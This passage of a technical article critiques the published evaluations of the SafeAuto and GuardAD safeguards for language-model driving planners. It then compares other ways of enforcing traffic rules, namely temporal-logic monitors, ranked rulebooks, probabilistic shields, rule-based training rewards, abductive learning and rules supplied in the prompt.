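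SafeAuto's scores in this test are best read as the result of one adaptation by the developers of a newer, competing method, who have little incentive to get the best results from SafeAuto. It needs considerable adaptation because Zhang and colleagues trained its weights, including those of the planner formulas, for a different planner, and because its recent-motion formulas need the car's past speed and course. Kim and colleagues collected accident videos from the web, where dashcam footage seldom comes with such data.

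Many of the benchmark's questions can evidently be answered from their wording alone. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to four open vision-language models with and without the videos. The models answered 62.61% correctly on average with the videos and 46.91% without them, while guessing would give 25%. This weakness doesn't directly affect the accident rate, which is based on separate judgements. But if the task scores in *GuardAD* draw on these questions, a higher score is weak evidence that the planner understood the scene better.

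Korkut and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They scored each question by how confidently text-only models answered it correctly and how much the video helped, then removed the questions that depended least on the video, leaving 4,088 of the 6,000. For a model that was not used to select the questions, the gain from seeing the video rose from 12.93 to 25.49 points. Repeating the GuardAD comparison on the videos behind these questions would be a modest improvement, but language models would still judge the driving.

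*GuardAD* also reports lower accident rates than the other safeguards under deliberate attacks, but these figures need checking. Every accident rate under attack differs from the corresponding rate without an attack by a whole number of percentage points, and the stated average reduction of 23.14 points doesn't match the 30.85 points in the table.

### Tests in a simulator and with a human driver

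In a simulator, the planner's answers affect what happens next, so no language model has to guess the outcome. The GuardAD experiment used CARLA, an open driving simulator, with a version of the DriveLM planner built on the language model LLaMA. The rise in route success mentioned earlier, from 8.46% to 12.32%, is a relative improvement of almost half, but the car still failed on about seven routes in eight. A safeguard can do little for a planner this weak, and the result may not carry over to one that already completes most routes.

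The developers also compared GuardAD with an experienced driver, who operated a real vehicle connected to the simulator. In each of 20 trials, a simulated pedestrian rushed into the lane. The developers recorded the trials, then gave the recordings to the DriveLM planner with and without GuardAD.

| Driver | Collisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| DriveLM | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD | 8 of 20 | 40% |

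Only the human's collisions took place in the simulation. For the planner, a trial counted as a collision if neither the planner nor GuardAD called for a stop in the 2.5 seconds before the marked time of collision. Under this rule, adding GuardAD can only reduce collisions, because it adds another way to call for a stop. A program that always called for a stop would have a collision rate of 0%.

The rule also counts late stops as successes. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop even under hard braking, but a stop command half a second before the collision leaves it only 7 metres. The time of collision used for the 13 trials where the human driver avoided the pedestrian is also unclear. The study shows that GuardAD sometimes calls for a stop when the planner doesn't, but the 40% is not comparable with the human driver's 35%.

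### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated GuardAD's tests. The closest evidence comes from a different safeguard that also accounts for how other road users move. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes this safeguard, which uses explicit rules to correct a learned driving system's throttle, brake and steering commands just before they reach the car.

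Their collision rule calculates the gap that the car needs in order to stop. For an obstacle that is coming towards the car, the gap depends on the closing speed, which is the speed at which the two approach each other:

safe gap = closing speed² / (2 × braking rate) + closing speed × brake delay

A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs a gap of 8.6 metres for a cyclist standing in its path, and 17.7 metres if the cyclist is riding towards it at 4 metres per second. A true-or-false predicate such as Closer(c, s) cannot express this difference, because it has the same value whether the cyclist is approaching slowly or fast. The guard gets speeds from radar, which measures them directly, rather than inferring them from several camera frames.

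A separate rule makes the car yield early when a pedestrian is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report that, on a simulator benchmark of unusual situations, the full five-rule guard raised the success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% without lowering the overall driving score. The learned system received no further training. Their result supports the general idea of checking a planner against the motion of other road users, but the study used neither a Markov logic network nor a language-model planner, so it doesn't confirm GuardAD's figures.

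## How other methods enforce traffic rules

Consider again a car moving at a steady speed towards a solid red light, with a planner that proposes to accelerate. SafeAuto adds up weights and, if accelerating loses, asks the planner again. Other methods intervene at different points:

| Method | What it needs | Result at the red light | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic monitor | Planned path, stop line, state of the light | Rejects a path that crosses the line | No approved path breaks the formula, if the facts are right |
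| Ranked rules | Several possible paths and an order of importance | Picks the path with the least serious violation | Lower rules never outweigh a higher one |
| Probabilistic shield | Planner's probabilities and the detector's confidence | Makes accelerating less probable | The planner becomes no less safe, if the safety model is right |
| Rules in training | Example scenes and a program that scores actions | The planner may have learned to stop | None for a single decision |
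| Rules in the prompt | The rule as text | The planner may follow the rule | None |

### Checking the planned path

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses it to write traffic rules. A simple red-light rule might be:

always (RedLight ⟹ ¬CrossLine)

A monitor tests this formula on a trajectory, which gives the car's planned position at each moment over the next few seconds. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the stop line and travelling at 50 km/h. If it holds its speed, it crosses the line after 1.4 seconds, so the monitor rejects the trajectory. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 19.3 metres and the trajectory passes. From 100 metres away, holding the speed for three seconds also passes, because the car doesn't reach the line. SafeAuto's formula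 allows the car to hold its speed at either distance. The trajectory must extend beyond the car's stopping distance, or the monitor will detect the violation too late for the car to stop before the line.

A monitor would also detect when a planner outputs "stop" but predicts a speed that keeps the car moving. The DriveLM version of SafeAuto's planner already predicts a three-second path, so a developer could add a monitor after the existing check.

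Signal temporal logic also measures how far a path is from breaking the rule. The braking car above has a margin of 0.7 metres. If it had started 18 metres from the line, the margin would be −1.3 metres. Some rules also specify a duration, such as standing still for at least one second at a stop sign. *TR2MTL* (2024) notes that metric and signal temporal logic can express these rules, but linear temporal logic, the basic version, is unsuitable for them.

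*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* proposes adding exceptions to a rule's condition, as in the earlier example of a police officer's directions. SafeAuto's formulas are for California, but formulas already exist for the traffic laws of China and Singapore, which makes it easier to match local law there. *FixDrive* (2025) uses these formulas, written in a language based on signal temporal logic, to find violations in simulated drives.

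A monitor only accepts or rejects a path, whereas an enforcer changes the command. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that alters a controller's output so that it strictly satisfies a safety property, with adaptive cruise control as the case study. At a red light, a similar program could replace a command to accelerate with one to brake. It would still let the car accelerate if the detector missed the light, and it could not stop the car in time if the car needed 19 metres to stop and had only 15.

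A complete system needs a plan for cases where no lawful path exists. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of fallbacks. The software first looks for a path that satisfies every rule, then may try to repair a path that fails. If neither works, it looks for the path with the least serious violation, which a safety operator or an automated system should approve. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. SafeAuto, by contrast, has only the planner's second answer as a fallback.

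### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

In a Markov logic network, several formulas with low weights can together outweigh one with a high weight. The example below uses "red light implies stop" and adds an invented formula against stopping when another car is close behind. The weights are also invented.

| Formula | Weight | Points for Stop | Points for Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light implies stop | 3 | 3 | 0 |
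| Planner's proposal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Car close behind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recent motion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 3 | 3.5 |

If these are the only two actions, accelerating has a probability of 0.62, even though the red-light rule has the largest weight. With ranked rules, the software compares the actions on the most important rule first and considers the next one only if they tie, which is called a lexicographic order. Stopping satisfies the red-light rule and accelerating breaks it, so the software chooses stopping without considering the other three formulas.

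Weights can reproduce a ranking if each one exceeds the total of all those below it. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, stopping wins because the top weight exceeds the other three combined, 8 to 7. Halder and colleagues point out that equivalent weights don't exist in general, but they do under certain conditions, such as when each rule is either satisfied or broken. SafeAuto's formulas meet that condition. If each of the 35 BDD-X formulas had its own rank and the weights doubled at each step, the top weight would be about 17 billion, though much smaller weights would be enough because few formulas apply in any one scene. A ranking is also easier to extend, because inserting a rule in the middle doesn't require changing all the weights above it.

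*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more flexible form of ranking, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly it is violated. A speed rule, for example, can measure how far over the limit the car went and for how long. A rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above lane rules lets a car cross a double line if it can't stop in time for an obstacle.

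A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can either squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If neither lane keeping nor clearance ranks above the other, the rulebook doesn't determine which path is better, and the developer can decide later. A Markov logic network always scores both paths, even if nobody has considered which is better.

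The two approaches also set priorities among rules differently. Censi and colleagues would ideally take the priorities from national regulations based on public debate. They allow details such as the usual clearance from obstacles to be learned from data, but rank the safety rules above those details. SafeAuto learns all its weights from data, including the weight of the red-light rule.

Halder and colleagues give an example in which a broken-down car blocks the lane. They rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in lane third, and grade each violation in whole numbers. The table shows four of their five paths. The last column uses weights of 32, 4 and 1, which are large enough to reproduce the ranking.

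| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Overtakes and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Stays in lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 48 |

In the plain sum, a collision counts no more than slow progress. Halder and colleagues similarly turn the ranking into a single number so that standard optimisation software can use it.

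Under a strict ranking, a negligible difference on the top rule can override a large difference on the next. For example, a path that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next beats a path that scores 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore group violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h could fall into the same band, and the lower rules would then decide between the paths. The developer has to choose the bands, and a poor choice could hide a difference that matters.

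### Making unsafe actions less probable

A shield is a program that keeps a learned planner from taking unsafe actions. Many shields simply accept or reject each action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead change the probabilities from which the planner draws its action:

new P(action) = P(action) × P(safe | action) / P(safe)

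P(safe) is the sum of P(action) × P(safe | action) over all actions. The probability that an action is safe is calculated by combining logical rules with uncertain facts. In the paper's example, the estimated probability of an obstacle ahead is 80%, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

For the red light, suppose the planner gives Accelerate a probability of 0.7, Keep 0.2 and Stop 0.1. Suppose also that only stopping is safe on red, and that all three actions are safe otherwise. The shield then produces these probabilities:

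| Detector's confidence in a red light | Accelerate | Keep | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SafeAuto finds the most probable action and compares it with the planner's proposal. The shield instead keeps a probability for every action, and the car picks an action at random according to those probabilities. At a confidence of 0.9, the car would still drive on in almost half of cases.

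Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that the shielded planner is always at least as safe as the original. In the row for 0.9, the probability of a safe action rises from 0.19 to 0.57. They measure safety with the shield's own model, so the guarantee can fail in practice if that model is wrong. They also assume that the planner draws its action at random from the new probabilities. If the planner had given Accelerate 0.95, Keep 0.03 and Stop 0.02 at the same confidence, such a draw would be safe 25% of the time, compared with 12% without the shield. Always taking the most probable action, which would still be Accelerate, would be safe only 10% of the time.

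The calculation resembles that of a Markov logic network, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If the detector's confidence in the red light is c, the shield adds log(1 / (1 − c)) to the log-odds of Stop over Accelerate. This is 2.3 when c is 0.9, 4.6 when c is 0.99, and infinite when c is 1. The red-light rule's weight therefore depends on the detector's confidence, whereas SafeAuto's weight is the same in every scene.

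Yang, Marra and colleagues tested the shield in three simple games. With noisy sensors, agents trained with it committed 51.3% fewer violations than agents without a shield, and 24.5% fewer than agents with a shield that accepts or rejects actions. The advantage over the accept-or-reject shield was about the same with perfect sensors (25.7%), so most of that advantage probably comes from learning through the shield rather than from handling uncertainty.

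In a car-racing game, the accept-or-reject shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. Yang, Marra and colleagues explain that the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia. SafeAuto's traffic rules have a similar gap because they leave out speed and distance.

Looking further ahead reduces violations, but computation time rises quickly. In a version of Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. One evaluation took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that the future steps may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

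To use a shield, the planner also has to provide a probability for each action. This is feasible for DriveLM's multiple-choice answers but harder for free text. If the planner learns with the shield, its probabilities may come to depend on the shield, so removing the shield after training could be dangerous.

### Rewarding lawful actions during training

Training can also teach a planner the rules directly, without a check in the car. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* describes a planner that outputs throttle and steering values. It first learned to imitate an automated driver on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. In a second stage, the training program drew four possible actions for each scene, predicted how the car would move, and scored each action:

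reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared difference from the expert's action

The rule score is +1 for each rule the action satisfies and −1 for each it breaks, and it leaves out rules that don't apply. If two rules apply, an action gets 1.05 before the last term if it satisfies both and 0.025 if it satisfies only one.

The three rules come from the UK Highway Code and cover driving at a speed that suits the conditions, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations. The table gives the results of the best training variant on about 3,600 new images. Scores for the individual rules range from −1 to +1.

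| Measure | Imitation only | With rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the second stage, the planner never slowed down as the giving-way rule requires. On icy roads, it met the speed rule 43.6% of the time, and rule training raised this to 100%. The paper attributes the 43.6% figure to demonstrations that didn't always follow the rules.

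The results give less clear support for the paper's conclusion that each rule taught its own behaviour. The violation rate for giving way rose from 0% to 6.1% when the giving-way rule was left out of the reward. But it also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule, even though the reward still included the giving-way rule in both cases. The paper doesn't explain this.

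The method may not help in the red-light case. A red light affects these three rules only if pedestrians are at a light-controlled crossing. A car that accelerates through a red light at an empty junction can satisfy all three, and only the penalty for departing from the expert discourages it. The training program would need a separate red-light rule.

A planner trained this way doesn't need a second answer while driving, so it avoids SafeAuto's delay. But with no check in the car, nothing stops the violations that remain, and there is no record of which rule an action broke. The pass rate is an average over recorded simulator scenes and may be lower on real roads. If the law changes or the car crosses a border, the developer has to retrain the planner instead of replacing a formula. The paper's test used the same checks as its training reward, so a mistake in them could make both the training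 and the results look better than they should.

### Learning the facts from the actions

Abductive learning uses rules to train the perception model. The usual driving example is the BDD-OIA dataset, from *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Each image has labels for four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and for 21 facts that explain them, such as a red light or a clear road.

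*BDD-OIA*, a worked example in the ABLkit software library, trains a neural network on 16,000 of these images using only the action labels. The network predicts the 21 facts, and rules derive the actions from them. One rule is that a red light, a traffic sign or an obstacle implies stopping. If the derived actions don't match the labels, the program looks for a small change to the facts that makes the actions match, then trains the network on the changed facts.

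Suppose an image is labelled "stop", but the network gives a red light a probability of 0.4 and an obstacle 0.2, so the rules derive "move forward". Changing either fact to true would correct the action. The program selects the red light because its probability is higher. If the driver stopped for a pedestrian, the network then learns to treat that pedestrian as a red light.

A network can choose the right action every time while confusing pedestrians with red lights, because both mean "stop". *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. If an emergency vehicle may cross on red, the network could let it drive towards a pedestrian. According to the paper, the only general way to rule out such shortcuts is to train on labels for the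 facts themselves. SafeAuto's detector has such labels for lights and signs.

ABLkit's program still applies the rules after training, but to facts that the network predicts. A second check using the same facts would find nothing wrong, so the check would need facts from an independent detector. The rules can also be incomplete. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives BDD-OIA's rule for turning left, which forbids the turn if there is an obstacle or a solid line, but not if there is a red light.

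### Giving the planner the rules as text

The simplest method is to put the rules in the planner's prompt. A full traffic code is long, so a retrieval program can select only the passages that seem relevant to the scene. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of retrieval for a language model that makes driving decisions.

Giving the planner traffic rules as text has some advantages. Developers don't have to define predicates, they can keep exceptions in the law's own words, and they can switch to another country's traffic code without retraining. The planner at least receives phrases such as "when it is safe", which SafeAuto's formulas leave out.

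Including a traffic rule in the prompt can't prevent an unlawful proposal, and retrieving rules brought only small gains on Ma and colleagues' exam questions. If the retrieval program doesn't detect a red light, it may not select the relevant rule at all. Supplying rules as text seems most useful for improving the first proposal, with a separate check afterwards.

### Soft weights or hard rules?

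Finite weights don't solve the problem of exceptions to traffic rules, although exceptions are the usual argument for using them. A rule with a finite weight is just as hard to outweigh when an exception applies as when none does. A hard rule can include the exceptions its author thought of, but Halder and colleagues consider it often intractable to write out every combination of conflicting rules in advance. Ranking the rules handles at least the cases where a more important rule is at stake, such as when a car crosses a line to avoid a collision.

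Uncertain facts are a better reason to use soft rules, because a hard rule applies just as strictly when the red light is a false detection. A developer can instead keep the rule hard and treat only the fact as uncertain, as a shield does, but must still choose how much risk to accept. For example, if the software rejects every action with less than a 99% chance of being safe, it will stop the car when it estimates a 5% chance that the light is red.

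The main advantage of hard rules is that they support a claim others can test by looking for a counterexample, such as "the car never accelerates when the detector reports a red light in its lane". A network with soft weights can support the same claim if the red-light rule outweighs everything that could oppose it, but the rule then works as a hard rule.

Hard or ranked rules should also be easier to audit. If a ranked list places the planner's proposal above the red-light rule, a regulator can see that and object. That ordering is harder to spot in a diagram of weights such as SafeAuto's. Halder and colleagues say weights are easy to misinterpret and depend heavily on the scenario. They also mention user studies that raise doubts about how well people understand signal temporal logic formulas, so an auditor may need a plain-language version of those too.

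The best way to handle a red light is probably to combine a hard rule with soft weights. The rule against crossing the line would override the planner's proposal and the car's recent motion, and the detector's confidence would determine when the rule applies. Soft weights could then determine which lawful action the car takes, such as braking gently or firmly, where a poor choice usually matters less.
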